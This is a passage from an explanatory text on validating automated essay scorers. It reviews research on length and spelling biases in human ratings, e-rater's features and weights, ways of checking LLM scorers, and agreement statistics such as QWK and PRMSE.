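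Even so, Perelman's figures matter to anyone who reuses a scorer. If a developer fits a program to 25-minute essays, the weight it gives to length reflects how length and ratings correlate under those conditions. A teacher who then uses the program on week-long assignments applies the same weight to essays whose length may be almost unrelated to their quality.

### Is length a sign of developed ideas or a source of bias?

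Kobrin and colleagues defended the SAT ratings by arguing that readers are supposed to reward the development of a point of view, which takes a certain length. They pointed to a 220-word essay that scored 11 and a 329-word essay that scored 12; the average essay had 290 words. These cases show that a high score didn't require a very long essay, but not whether readers would have given these writers lower scores for making the same points in fewer words.

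Powers recommended two kinds of study for deciding such cases, and Fleckenstein and colleagues did both. A correlational study can check whether length still predicts ratings after researchers account for other explanations, and an experiment can test whether length causes the difference in ratings.

Their first study covered 2,722 upper-secondary students in Germany and Switzerland, who had 30 minutes to write an essay in English on whether a teacher's ability to relate to students matters more than knowledge of the subject. Trained ETS raters scored the essays from 0 to 5 on the TOEFL rubric. The essays averaged 311 words with a standard deviation of 82, so two standard deviations of padding would be about 164 words.

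The researchers estimated each student's proficiency in English from a school grade, reading and listening tests, and the student's opinion of their own writing. Proficiency correlated with length at 0.36, close to the invented 0.4. Proficiency and background variables such as gender and general cognitive ability together explained 38% of the variance in the ratings. Adding length raised this to 62%. If length had mattered only as a sign of proficiency in English, it should have added little. The researchers said the extra 24 percentage points could be interpreted as evidence of bias.

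The regression at the start of this section supplies another explanation. Suppose the ETS raters judged writing skill alone. A school grade and a listening test overlap with that skill but miss part of it, such as the ability to develop an argument. If students who develop arguments well also write more, length carries information about that ability and would improve the prediction even with unbiased raters, just as it did for the invented program. Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledged that their measure of proficiency was incomplete and suggested adding grammar, vocabulary and writing in the student's first language.

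For the second study, the researchers selected 45 essays from the first on which both ETS raters had agreed, five for each combination of three scores (2, 3 and 4) and three lengths. Short essays had at most 261 words and long ones at least 319. Then 84 trainee teachers, who had not rated texts of this kind before, each marked nine essays on the same rubric, one from each combination. Because the ETS scores were equally distributed across the lengths, any difference between the average marks the trainees gave long and short essays would suggest that length had biased them.

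| ETS score | Short essays | Medium-length essays | Long essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 3.04 | 3.15 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.76 |
| All | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 |

The trainees marked long essays lower, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Two earlier studies of teachers had found higher grades for longer texts. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggested that the trainees saw writing in a foreign language mainly as avoiding mistakes, and longer texts usually contain more of them. The trainees may also have expected more polish because German school exams usually allow about 90 minutes for such an essay.

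But the interpretation of this result depends on what an ETS score of 3 means. Suppose the ETS raters add 0.3 points for each standard deviation of length. If two essays both get a 3 and one is two standard deviations longer, 0.6 more of the longer essay's score comes from length, so its writer has shown less skill. A trainee who judged skill alone would rightly give it a lower score. The same averages could therefore come from a bias against length in the trainees alone, or from a bias towards length in the ETS raters alone.

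The pattern across the rows doesn't quite fit the simplest form of the second explanation. If ETS raters gave every long essay the same bonus, the trainees should have marked long essays down by similar amounts at all three scores. But the gap between short and long was 0.84 for the weakest essays and 0.19 for the other two groups. The trainees may have objected mainly to long essays that were also bad. However, each cell of the table is based on five essays, and some combinations of length and score were rare. Only 15 of the 1,308 available essays were long with a score of 2, so the ones in the experiment may have been unusual in other ways.

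Fleckenstein and colleagues thought it implausible that beginners would be less biased than highly trained raters, and concluded that the experts were at least partly right to consider length. But they also cite two comparisons in which experienced raters' scores followed length slightly more closely than novices' scores did. With experience, raters may learn to recognise developed ideas or to use length as a shortcut.

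Neither study can settle the dispute because both define essay quality by ratings. In the first, the researchers wanted to know whether the ratings were biased but had no other measure of the essays to compare them with. In the second, they used the same ratings to decide which long and short essays were equally good. Adding essays or raters would make the averages more precise but not remove this circularity.

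To test whether raters reward length itself, Kobrin and colleagues proposed writing essays on the same topic with the same examples, so that they differ only in length, and having readers score them in the usual way. If the longer version only repeats its points and gets a higher mark, the raters are biased under any definition of argument. In *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013) used software to study "shell language" in GRE essays, meaning stock phrases that would fit around almost any argument. This filler is harder to classify, because it can help organise an essay but a student can also memorise it before seeing the question.

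The evidence suggests that some of the link between length and ratings is legitimate, especially in short timed essays, but nobody has established how much. A developer can't treat the whole link as bias, or assume that length is relevant because raters reward it. In the invented program, the dispute about raters is over whether length should get a weight of 0.22 or 0.52, and even the lower weight would reward Ben's repetitions.

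### Spelling in marks for content

Spelling allows a cleaner test, because an experimenter can misspell words without changing the argument. In *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, Jansen, Vögelin and colleagues (2021) prepared two versions of each of four English essays by secondary-school students, one with about one error in spelling or punctuation per 100 words and the other with seven. Fifty-one trainee teachers each marked all four essays, two with few errors and two with many. They gave each essay an overall mark and seven separate marks, only one of them for spelling and punctuation.

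The errors lowered the average spelling mark from 3.18 to 1.78 on a four-level scale, as they should have. They also lowered the average marks for vocabulary, from 2.74 to 2.31, and for supporting arguments, from 2.84 to 2.64, although the arguments were the same. Marks for grammar, paragraph organisation and task completion fell too. Only the mark for the introduction and conclusion showed no reliable change. When the impression made by one feature affects judgements of others, psychologists call it a halo effect.

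A halo effect matters for a scorer that reports several marks. If Texas raters let a misspelling such as "experince" lower the mark for organisation and development, a program fitted to that mark will learn the same deduction. It will agree better with the raters while departing from the rubric. It may also tell a student whose only problem is spelling to improve her argument, an example Jansen and colleagues give of misleading feedback.

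In their second experiment, 30 of 66 trainees first read a sentence stating that spelling errors strongly influence teachers. The warning reduced the halo effect on three of the six marks that spelling should not have affected. The gap between the versions in the mark for support of arguments was 0.07 of a point among trainees who read the warning and more than 0.6 among the rest. The warning made no reliable difference to the marks for grammar, paragraph organisation, or the introduction and conclusion. A developer could easily try such a warning before collecting training data, but would have to check whether it worked for each mark.

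Instructions and rubrics have a mixed record of keeping irrelevant features out of human ratings. Jansen and colleagues describe experiments from the 1960s in which Scannell and Marshall asked people to judge versions of a history essay only on content. The versions differed only in their errors, but those with more than three spelling errors per 100 words got lower marks.

In *Reliability and validity of rubrics for assessment through writing*, Rezaei and Lovorn (2010) gave raters a rubric that allotted 10 of 100 points to mechanics such as spelling and grammar. They wrote one polished essay on globalisation that largely missed the question, and another that answered every part but contained 20 errors. Education students using the rubric gave the polished essay an average of 68.0 and the other 58.5. Business students gave the two almost equal marks, 58.4 and 59.2.

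The second essay could still have scored 90 after losing all 10 points for mechanics, so the raters clearly deducted for other things. Rezaei and Lovorn attributed the other deductions to the influence of the errors. Their design supports that conclusion less firmly than Jansen and colleagues' design does, because the two essays were different texts with different raters. Some of the errors also affected sentence structure, which could reasonably count against clarity.

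The edited essays in these experiments might be unusual, so Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues used unaltered ones in *Pursuing fair writing assessment* (2026). They had 200 trainee teachers mark stories by sixth-graders learning English on nine criteria, and compared their marks with expert ratings. Spelling and vocabulary had the most influence on marks for other criteria. The trainees' marks for communicative effect depended more on other qualities of the text than on communicative effect itself. This design represents classroom texts more realistically, but it treats the expert ratings as correct. If the experts showed a weaker form of the same halo effect, the comparison would reveal only the difference.

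Most of these raters were students or trainees, and professional raters receive training meant to prevent such effects. Condor (2024), in *Predicting Short Response Ratings with Non-Content Related Features*, examined subject experts' ratings of 7,065 short answers to mathematics questions. The rubrics covered only content, and ratings ran from 0 to 3 or 0 to 4, depending on the question. Each additional word was associated with a rating 0.01 points higher, or half a point for 50 words, though this varied considerably between questions. Answers with more grammar mistakes tended to get lower ratings.

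Condor cautioned that this doesn't show that the experts used length or grammar to rate the answers. The analysis included no direct measure of whether the mathematics was right, and a longer answer may contain more of the explanation that the rubric asks for. Answers with at least one common phrase scored 0.7 higher, but these were phrases that occurred often in the highest-rated answers to the same question, so many of them probably expressed correct content. The study shows which surface features a program could use to predict these ratings, whether or not the experts used them.

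### What happens when a program learns from biased ratings

In *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets*, Wind, Wolfe and colleagues used data from a large writing assessment to study the effects of raters who are too severe or give too many marks in the middle of the scale. They found that a scorer trained on such ratings may reproduce these patterns. Averaging over more raters reduces errors that differ from person to person, but it does not remove a shared preference for long or well-spelled essays.

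In *Automated Essay Scoring in the Presence of Biased Ratings*, Amorim, Cançado and Veloso (2018) tried to remove suspect ratings before training. They had 1,840 essays that Brazilian students had written for a national exam, each with one rating and a comment from the rater. They treated a rating as probably biased if the subjective wording of its comment was unusual. For testing, they also had 50 essays to which three linguists, with unlimited time and instructions to be impartial, had given similar scores.

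Of the several programs they trained, a small neural network did best. When they removed 30% of the training essays, its QWK with ordinary ratings fell from 0.446 to 0.386, but its QWK on the 50 carefully marked essays rose from 0.521 to 0.571. Losing training data would normally lower both figures, so the network had probably learned something from the removed ratings that ordinary raters shared and careful ones did not.

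The test used only fifty essays, and odd wording in a comment is only an indirect sign of bias. Amorim and colleagues also did not establish whether the suspect ratings were related to length or spelling. But the two figures moved in opposite directions, as in the invented example, where biased raters raised the program's agreement and lowered its correlation with skill. If the developer had tested the Brazilian program only against more ordinary ratings, cleaning the training set would have looked like a mistake.

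## Evidence from how the scorer is built

A developer who suspects that raters favour long or well-spelled essays can try to keep those preferences out of the scorer by choosing which features it measures and how to weight them. The design then provides part of the validity evidence, because anyone can examine the features and their weights and object to any that are irrelevant to the construct.

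### From the rubric to the features

Suppose the college with the placement test builds such a scorer. Its rubric asks the writer to take a position, give distinct reasons, answer the main objection, and write sentences a reader can follow. The developer matches each measurement the software could make with a line of the rubric.

| Candidate feature | Line of the rubric | Decision |
|---|---|---|
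| Rate of grammar errors | Sentences a reader can follow | Keep |
| Number of distinct reasons | Distinct reasons | Keep |
| Average word length | None | Remove |
| Number of words | None | Remove |
| None available | Answer to the main objection | Build a feature or have people mark it |

Average word length might predict the ratings quite well, but the college did not ask for long words. A developer who starts from the available software instead of the rubric can easily miss the last row.

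The rubric has to come first because raters differ in what they value. In a research note for ETS, Deane describes early studies in which some raters cared most about grammar and mechanics, and others about ideas. A program fitted to their overall marks would learn some mixture of these preferences that nobody had chosen. Ben-Simon and Bennett argue that writing experts should judge whether each feature is relevant, look for missing features and evaluate the weights, but note that developers may never ask the experts to do this.

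Experts also have to check how the software computes each feature. According to Chen, Zhang and Bejar's *An Investigation of the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine's Grammar, Usage, Mechanics* (2017), programs such as e-rater generally calculate the score from broad "macrofeatures", which they derive from many "microfeatures". Experts who approve "grammar" as a feature are therefore also approving the particular errors the program counts.

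### How e-rater V.2 measures an essay

The version of e-rater that Attali and Burstein described in 2006 has ten features. Four are rates of errors in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. To find grammar errors, the program learns from a large collection of edited text how often particular words and parts of speech occur next to each other, then looks for pairs in the student's essay that are much rarer than expected. Two more measure how uncommon the essay's words are and their average length.

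Another two features compare the essay's vocabulary with that of essays people have already marked. The program gives each word in the essay a weight:

weight = (count of the word ÷ count of the essay's most frequent word) × log(*N* ÷ *n*)

Here *N* is the number of training essays and *n* is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every training essay gets a weight of zero, because log 1 is 0, so the comparison depends only on words that appear in some essays but not all. The program calculates similar weights for the training essays at each score level. One feature is the score level whose vocabulary the essay matches best, and the other is how similar the essay's vocabulary is to that of the top level. Neither feature depends on word order, so reversing the order of the sentences would leave both unchanged.

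The remaining two features are organisation and development. Both rely on software, trained on human-annotated essays, that divides the text into discourse units such as the thesis, main ideas, supporting ideas and conclusion. The organisation feature compares these units with a minimum five-paragraph essay, which has an introduction, three main ideas with support for each, and a conclusion. A missing unit lowers the value, but a fourth main idea doesn't raise it. The development feature is based on the average length of the units.

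To produce a mark, e-rater puts all ten features on a common scale, takes a weighted average, and adjusts the result so that its marks have the same average and spread as a human rater's.

### How length gets back in

None of the ten features is called length, and Attali and Burstein tried to make them "relatively independent of essay length". Dividing the number of errors by the number of words reduces the effect of length. But many essays contain no errors of a given type, which makes the error rates hard to analyze statistically, so the program adds 1 to every error count before dividing. Suppose Ana's 220-word essay and Ben's 520-word essay contain no grammar errors. Ana's adjusted rate is 1/220 and Ben's is 1/520, so the program treats her as if she had made about 2.4 times as many errors per word as he did.

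Organisation and development probably matter more. An earlier form of V.2, which had 12 features including essay length, simply counted the discourse units and measured their average length. Bennett and Ben-Simon (2005), in *Toward Theoretically Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, pointed out that multiplying these two numbers gives the length of the essay. In logarithms:

log(number of units) + log(average length of a unit) = log(number of words)

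A scorer that gave equal weight to the two logarithms would therefore be scoring essay length. If the software found 5 units averaging 44 words in Ana's essay and 10 units averaging 52 words in Ben's, Ben's essay would score higher on both features.

The 2006 version weakens this link by counting only the first three main ideas. But if the software labels three of Ben's restatements as main ideas, he still gets full credit. Padding within a unit also still raises its length. In the model for seventh-grade essays, regression gave organisation 33% of the total weight and development 20%. The two vocabulary-matching features together averaged 15% of the weight across all the models.

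Some of that weight is legitimate, but padding can also raise the score, and how much depends on how the software divides the padded essay. A 1999 version of e-rater depended more heavily on length. In *Beyond Essay Length*, Chodorow and Burstein found that it explained little of the variation in human scores for TOEFL essays beyond what length already explained.

### Should regression or experts set the weights?

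A developer can choose weights by regression or ask experts how much each feature should count. Attali and Burstein found that weights other than the statistically best ones worked about as well. This is possible because the features correlate. For example, two features might each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.5. If one scorer weights them 0.7 and 0.3 and another weights them 0.3 and 0.7, the two scorers' marks still correlate at 0.90.

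The choice matters much more for unusual essays. An essay that is two standard deviations above average on one feature and one standard deviation below average on the other gets 1.1 from the first scorer and −0.1 from the second. Essays like Ben's, which are long but weakly argued, are unusual in this way, so a correlation calculated over all essays can hide how much the weights affect their scores.

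Ben-Simon and Bennett compared the two methods using the 12-feature version of e-rater. Their data came from the 2002 National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a United States government survey of what students know and can do. In it, 1,255 eighth-grade students each typed one informative and one persuasive essay. The researchers used the essays of 250 students to build the scorers and those of the other 1,005 to test them. Two committees, each with five writing experts, divided 100 points among five groups of features. They first set weights without knowing how e-rater measured each group, then revised them after learning about the features. Only one committee saw the regression weights before making its final decision.

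These are the weights for the informative essay, in percent:

| Group of features | Regression | Both committees, initial | Committee that saw the regression weights, final | Committee that did not, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | 43 | 13 and 16 | 25 | 23 |
| Organisation and development | 14 | 37 and 36 | 24 | 29 |
| Topical analysis (matching vocabulary) | 6 | 28 and 35 | 19 | 40 |
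| Word complexity | 8 | 11 and 9 | 13 | 6 |
| Essay length | 30 | 11 and 4 | 19 | 2 |

ETS commonly fixed the weight for length at 30% and used regression to set the other weights. The committees' average weights were initially close to each other and far from the regression weights, mainly because the committees wanted content and organisation to decide most of the mark. But individual members of the committee that did not see the regression weights gave organisation and development anything from 0 to 50.

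The next table shows how the resulting marks correlated with other measures. The first number in each pair is for the informative essay and the second is for the persuasive one. The last column gives the correlations with the students' performance on two other NAEP essays, which different raters marked.

| Source of the marks | Weight on length | *r* with a human rating | *r* with essay length | *r* with other NAEP writing |
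|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | – | – | 0.57, 0.66 | 0.52, 0.56 |
| Regression weights | 30% | 0.67, 0.72 | 0.81, 0.84 | 0.49, 0.53 |
| Committee that saw them | 19% | 0.66, 0.73 | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.49, 0.53 |
| Committee that did not | 2% | 0.59, 0.68 | 0.73, 0.76 | 0.44, 0.52 |

The committee that saw the regression weights cut the weight on length from 30% to 19%, but the resulting marks followed length more closely than before. Ben-Simon and Bennett traced this to the weight the committee added to organisation and development, which largely duplicate length. The combined weight on length, organisation and development went from 44% to 43% on one essay and from 39% to 48% on the other.

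The other committee gave the length feature almost no weight. The resulting marks correlated with length less than the other two sets of machine marks in the table, though still more than the human ratings did. However, these marks also agreed less with the human ratings and were no better at predicting the students' other writing. When the researchers applied the same weights to four new NAEP questions, the average marks were 0.58 to 1.13 standard deviations below the human averages.

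A likely reason is that the experts chose weights for the qualities they cared about, while the scorer applied those weights to its measurements of those qualities. The committee that did not see the regression weights gave about a quarter of the total weight to one feature, the similarity of an essay's vocabulary to that of top-scoring essays. Regression gave this feature no weight for either question. In their own data, Attali and Burstein found that both vocabulary-matching features had very low reliability, so a student's value on one essay hardly predicted their value on another. Content may well deserve 40% of a writing score, but features that measure it poorly should not be given that much weight.

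Regression, by contrast, reduces the weight on poorly measured qualities, as in the invented scorer for the argument test, and relies more on whatever else predicts the ratings. Ben-Simon and Bennett suggested that experts start from the regression weights and change them only moderately. Their results show that such a change can leave length as influential as before, so the developer should check the correlation between scores and length after every change.

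Another option is to weight all features equally. Attali (2007), in *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, reports that a version of e-rater with equal weights kept the same high reliability and had a significantly lower correlation with essay length. This suggests that scores can correlate less with length without becoming less consistent. But equal weights have no particular connection to a rubric, and they change whenever the developer splits one feature into two.

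### What the features leave out

Changing the weights can't make the score measure a quality that none of the features measure. The NAEP experts thought e-rater's style feature missed personal voice, figurative language and purposeful repetition. It could also penalise them, because the program counted repetition and many short sentences as errors. The experts mentioned Hemingway's short sentences and the repetitions in Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. They also thought the five-paragraph model encouraged a "superficial, template-based approach to writing", and that a single well-developed idea might be enough for an informative essay.

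These gaps affected the weights too. The weights had to add up to 100, so an expert who took points away from a badly measured quality had to give them to another feature. Some members raised the weight of certain features only because they disliked them less than the others. A committee's final weights therefore only partly reflect what its members valued in writing.

For each question, the researchers also gave each committee 60 essays whose human rating differed by at least two points from the machine mark based on that committee's weights. The members saw both marks without knowing which was which, and chose one or gave their own. The committee that had not seen the regression weights largely rejected the marks produced with its own weights. Its members' average marks correlated with the human ratings at 0.80 and 0.86 on the two questions, and with the machine marks at 0.28 and 0.36.

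The comparison was reasonably fair because either the human or the machine mark could have been wrong in these cases, but it covers only large disagreements. Most of the experts' reasons concerned content and organisation. Some of the essays on which they sided with the human rater merely copied the article or restated the question, and the machine had given these a higher mark than the human had.

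Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023) describe similar gaps in automated essay scoring generally. Citing Deane's *On the Relation Between Automated Essay Scoring and Modern Views of the Writing Construct* (2013), they write that such systems cannot measure whether the content is meaningful, how good the argument is or whether the writing is rhetorically effective, and can measure organisation only indirectly. They also cite a 2008 study in which content accounted for 1 to 6% of the variance in scores from Criterion, an ETS writing service that uses e-rater. Both NAEP committees had initially wanted topical analysis to count for more than a quarter.

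ETS has since extended the program and now lists discourse coherence and sentence variety among its features. But coverage also matters for feedback. *Modeling Writing Traits in a Formative Essay Corpus* found that students who used Criterion made consistent improvements in grammar, usage and spelling between drafts, but only marginal improvements in organisation. This is what one would expect if students worked on the problems the program could identify, but it doesn't prove that the choice of features directed their effort, because spelling is also easier to fix than organisation.

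Developers can prompt an LLM to judge aspects of writing that e-rater's ten features could not detect, such as whether an essay answers an objection. But a fine-tuned LLM has no list of named features and weights for a committee to examine, and a prompt describes only what the model should do. Researchers use attribution, probing and written rationales to investigate what the model actually does.

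### Which words moved the score?

Attribution divides a mark among the words of the essay. The simplest method is to delete a word, score the essay again and record the difference. Some methods use the model's internal calculations to estimate how sensitive the mark is to each word. Others average a word's effect over different combinations of the surrounding words.

Averaging is useful because a word's effect on the score often depends on which other words are present. Suppose an essay gets 2.0 without the word "because" or the reason that follows it, 2.0 with "because" alone, 2.2 with the reason alone, and 2.8 with both. "Because" contributes nothing if it is added first and 0.6 if it is added second, for an average of 0.3. The reason contributes 0.2 if it is added first and 0.8 if it is added second, for an average of 0.5. These averages, known as Shapley values, add up to the total rise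 of 0.8.

Attribution can reveal a proxy that consists of particular words. If "plethora" raises the mark in every essay that contains it, however badly the writer uses it, the developer has found a problem. Length is harder to detect this way because its effect is spread over the whole essay. Imagine a scorer that uses this formula:

mark = 1 + 0.007 × (number of words) + 0.3 if the essay contains "however"

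If Ben uses "however" once in his 520 words, his mark is 1 + 3.64 + 0.3, or 4.94. Deleting "however" lowers it by 0.307, and deleting any other word lowers it by 0.007. A display that highlights the most influential words would pick out "however" and leave the rest almost blank. An expert might conclude that the scorer rewards contrasting ideas, although length contributed twelve times as much to the mark. Adding up the small effects would show how much length contributed, but a developer would have to think to do it.

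Another weakness of deletion is that it often leaves an ungrammatical sentence, so the mark may fall because of the broken grammar instead of the missing idea. Replacing a word with a suitable alternative avoids this, but the result then depends on which alternative the researcher chose.

### What does the model represent?

In probing, a researcher runs many essays through the scorer, saves the scorer's internal numbers for each, and fits a simple model that uses those numbers to predict a property such as essay length or whether the writer answers an objection. If the predictions are accurate on new essays, the internal numbers contain information about that property.

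A scorer may not use all the information that a probe can find in it. Suppose a scorer represents each essay with two numbers, one for the quality of the argument and one for length, and calculates the mark from the first alone. A probe could predict length perfectly from the second number. But changing that number would never change a mark, so the probe's success would not prove that the scorer is biased.

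A probe can also make a scorer appear to represent a skill that it doesn't. Suppose essay length and skill in arguing correlate at 0.4, and the scorer represents only length. A probe for skill will still make predictions that correlate with skill at 0.4, by relying on length. To rule this out, the researcher can probe among essays of the same length, where a probe of such a scorer would no longer predict skill.

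A researcher can test whether the scorer uses information about a property by changing the internal numbers that represent it and letting the model finish calculating the mark. If the mark stays the same, those numbers probably didn't affect it. If the mark changes, the numbers did affect it, but the researcher still has to check that editing them didn't also alter something else, such as the representation of how well the ideas are developed.

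### Why a good rationale can mislead

A prompted LLM can explain its marks in ordinary language, but the explanation may not mention the length that raised Ben's mark. An explanation written after the mark can't have influenced it.

If the model writes its explanation before the mark, as in the Estonian study, the explanation can influence the mark. But the explanation can itself depend on a proxy. The length of Ben's essay may make the model more likely to write "several well-developed points", and that phrase may make a 5 more likely. The explanation would then help cause the mark, but the reader would not learn from it that length played a part.

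An expert can catch some of these errors by comparing the rationale with the essay, since Ben makes only one point. This comparison won't reveal the error when the rationale is true. Suppose another student makes one excellent point and pads the essay around it. The LLM correctly praises the point and gives a 5, but would have given a 4 without the padding. The experts in Casabianca and colleagues' study judged only whether GPT-4's reasons were accurate, so their judgments don't show whether those reasons produced the marks.

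To test what caused a mark, the developer has to change the rationale or the essay. One way is to replace the rationale with one written for a weaker essay. If the mark doesn't fall, the stated reasons probably had little influence. Another way is to remove the essay's padding and ask for a new rationale and mark. If the mark falls from 5 to 4 on repeated runs while the rationale still praises the same point in the same terms, the original rationale left out something that affected the mark.

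### LLM judgements with regression weights

Scorers like Walsh and Ivan's, which use a regression to weight an LLM's judgements, restore some of e-rater's openness. A committee of experts could also set the weights, as in the NAEP study.

The features can be much closer to the construct than e-rater's were. One of the NAEP experts wanted the program to judge organisation by claims and evidence instead of the five-paragraph format. An LLM can do this if the feature's definition includes identifying each claim and the evidence for it. The college could define "distinct reasons" so that Ben's four restatements count as one, add a feature for answering the main objection, and leave out spelling and length.

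Length can still affect the mark through the LLM's judgements, much as it did through discourse units, and an effect too small to notice in one feature can matter in the total. Suppose the college uses five features, each with a weight of 0.25 points per standard deviation, and padding an essay raises the LLM's judgement of each feature by 0.2 standard deviations. The mark then rises by 5 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.25 points. Random errors of the same size would partly cancel, and their combined effect would typically be only 0.11 points.

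Fitting the weights to ratings can make this worse. If raters favour long essays, a feature that the LLM judges partly by length will predict the ratings better and may get a larger weight. Experts who set the weights could repeat the NAEP committee's mistake and give a large weight to an important quality that the LLM judges badly. In either case, the developer should check the features before weighting them. People can label a sample of answers using the same definitions, and the developer can see whether the LLM gives longer answers higher levels than shorter ones with the same human label. The people labelling may also favour longer answers, so the developer should also pad some answers and have the LLM judge them again.

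Walsh and Ivan tested their own scorer of this type by editing answers. When an edit changes a mark in this design, the developer can multiply the change in each feature by its weight to find which judgements were responsible. If padding an answer raised "distinct reasons" and left four of the college's other features the same, the developer would know to rewrite the definition of "distinct reasons". With a single mark from a prompted LLM, the developer would know only that something had gone wrong.

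## Evidence from statistics on scored responses

Developers normally begin by comparing a scorer's marks with human ratings on answers not used in training. This comparison is good at finding inaccurate scorers, but to find out whether a scorer relies on a proxy such as length, developers must also measure the proxy and include it in the analysis.

### The usual limits on agreement

Many testing programmes use the limits in Williamson, Xi and Breyer's framework, summarised in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023). The quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) or correlation between machine marks and human ratings should be at least 0.70 and less than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters. The standardised mean difference should be less than 0.15. This is the difference between the average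 machine mark and the average human rating, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings.

The threshold is 0.70 because at that correlation the machine marks account for about half of the variance in the ratings (0.70² = 0.49). This threshold can be too lenient if raters are very consistent. When two raters agree at 0.90, a scorer that agrees with them at 0.72 is a poor replacement for either, and the limit on lost agreement would exclude it. The limit on the mean difference excludes a scorer that ranks essays correctly but marks them all too low or too high.

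In its 2021 guide to scoring, ETS treats such limits as checkpoints within a wider decision about validity, fairness and reliability, not as pass marks. It recommends stricter limits for high-stakes tests and accepts a somewhat lower QWK for questions with few score points, where QWK tends to be lower. It also checks the mean difference within each group of test takers.

Agreement also depends on which responses are scored. Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, objects to a widely publicised 2012 study that found scoring programs as accurate as human readers. Half of the study's writing samples were short one-paragraph responses instead of essays, and the researchers had not defined the writing skill they were measuring.

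### Correcting for inconsistent raters

A scorer can also miss the 0.70 limit because the raters are inconsistent. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) corrects for this by comparing machine marks with the true rating, which is the average mark an answer would get from all possible trained raters:

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared difference between machine mark and true rating) ÷ (variance of the true ratings)

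A PRMSE of 1 means the machine predicts the true ratings perfectly, and a PRMSE of 0 means it does no better than giving every answer the average mark.

Nobody can observe a true rating, but a developer can estimate both parts of the formula if two people have rated a sample of the answers. Suppose the ratings have a variance of 1.0, and the average squared difference between two ratings of the same answer is 0.6. Each rating contributes half of that difference, so the variance of rater error is 0.3 and the variance of the true ratings is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. Suppose also that the average squared difference between the machine marks and single ratings is 0.45. If rater error is unrelated to the machine marks, it accounts for 0.3 of this, which leaves 0.15 as the average squared difference between the machine marks and the true ratings. The PRMSE is therefore 1 − 0.15/0.7, or about 0.79.

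In the same data, a single human rating has a mean squared error of 0.30 against the true rating, so its PRMSE is 1 − 0.30/0.70, or 0.57. The machine predicts the raters' average opinion better than one rater does. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026), a study of LLM graders for schools, reports PRMSE alongside QWK and recommends this comparison with a second rater.

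One of the case studies in the ETS guide shows how much the correction can matter. It concerns five short questions in social studies:

| Question | QWK, two raters | QWK, machine and rater | PRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Questions 1 and 3 had similarly poor QWK values, but for different reasons. The raters were consistent on question 1, so most of the disagreement there came from the scoring program. On question 3, the raters often disagreed with each other, and the program predicted their average rating fairly well. The testing programme decided to leave question 1 out of the reported scores, partly because a review had found that its wording might cause problems.

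The two statistics can also conflict in the opposite direction. Casabianca and colleagues found a question with a QWK of 0.86 but a PRMSE of only 0.25. Rounding is one possible cause. A program that gave 0.45 to every wrong answer and 0.55 to every right one would have perfect marks after rounding to 0 and 1. Before rounding, however, the marks for right and wrong answers would differ by only 0.1, and if half the answers were right, the PRMSE would be 0.19.

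To find out how high PRMSE should be, Casabianca and colleagues used an English test taken by 11,532 schoolchildren. The machine marks on one question had a PRMSE of 0.986. The researchers made these marks worse in various ways and recalculated every student's total score. In a shortened test of 16 questions, the original machine marks put 98.8% of students at the same proficiency level as human ratings did. When random error reduced the PRMSE to about 0.5, this agreement fell to about 90%. In the full test of 32 questions, it stayed near 97%.

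They suggested 0.70 as a possible minimum but warned that unless PRMSE is above roughly 0.95, the machine marks may contain construct-irrelevant variance that the human ratings do not. The study altered only one question, and a small effect on the total does not prove that the marks for that question reflect the skill, because in a long test even a worthless mark on one question changes few totals.

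### A preference that all raters share

PRMSE removes only the errors that differ from rater to rater. If every rater adds 0.3 points for each standard deviation of length, the true rating includes that bonus, because the true rating is an average of ratings. Comparing two raters does not reveal the bonus either, since both add it to the same essay.

When its raters favoured long essays, the invented scorer for the argument test became a worse measure of skill, but its PRMSE improves from 0.54 to 0.66. The raters made no random errors, so PRMSE here equals the squared correlation between the machine marks and their ratings. The standardised mean difference stays at zero because the average machine mark equals the average rating with or without the bias.

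ETS accepts agreement as validity evidence only if there is separate evidence that the raters follow the rubric and are not biased as a group. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000), in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, had already warned that agreement might reflect "the sharing of largely irrelevant variation", and gave essay length as a possible example.

### Can a word count do better?

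A QWK is easier to interpret alongside the QWK that a scorer would achieve using only length. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, a study of whether schools could score essays on their own computers, without sending students' writing to a company. They tested four open LLMs small enough to run on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The models scored 1,199 essays on eight questions, giving either one overall mark or separate marks for traits such as organisation, which the researchers then combined.

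A length-only scorer gave the shortest essay on each question the lowest possible mark and the longest the highest, and scaled the rest between them by length. It reached an average quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.523, compared with 0.388 for the best LLM tested and 0.769 between two human raters.

The length-only scorer's scale depended on the shortest and longest essays in the test set, an advantage a real scorer would lack. The best LLM result relied on a similar adjustment. When the researchers set the LLM's scale using 30 other essays per question, its QWK fell slightly, to 0.361. They did not repeat this for the length-only scorer, but the gap is wide enough that the conclusion would probably hold. The LLMs tested have at most 3 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest LLMs of 2026.

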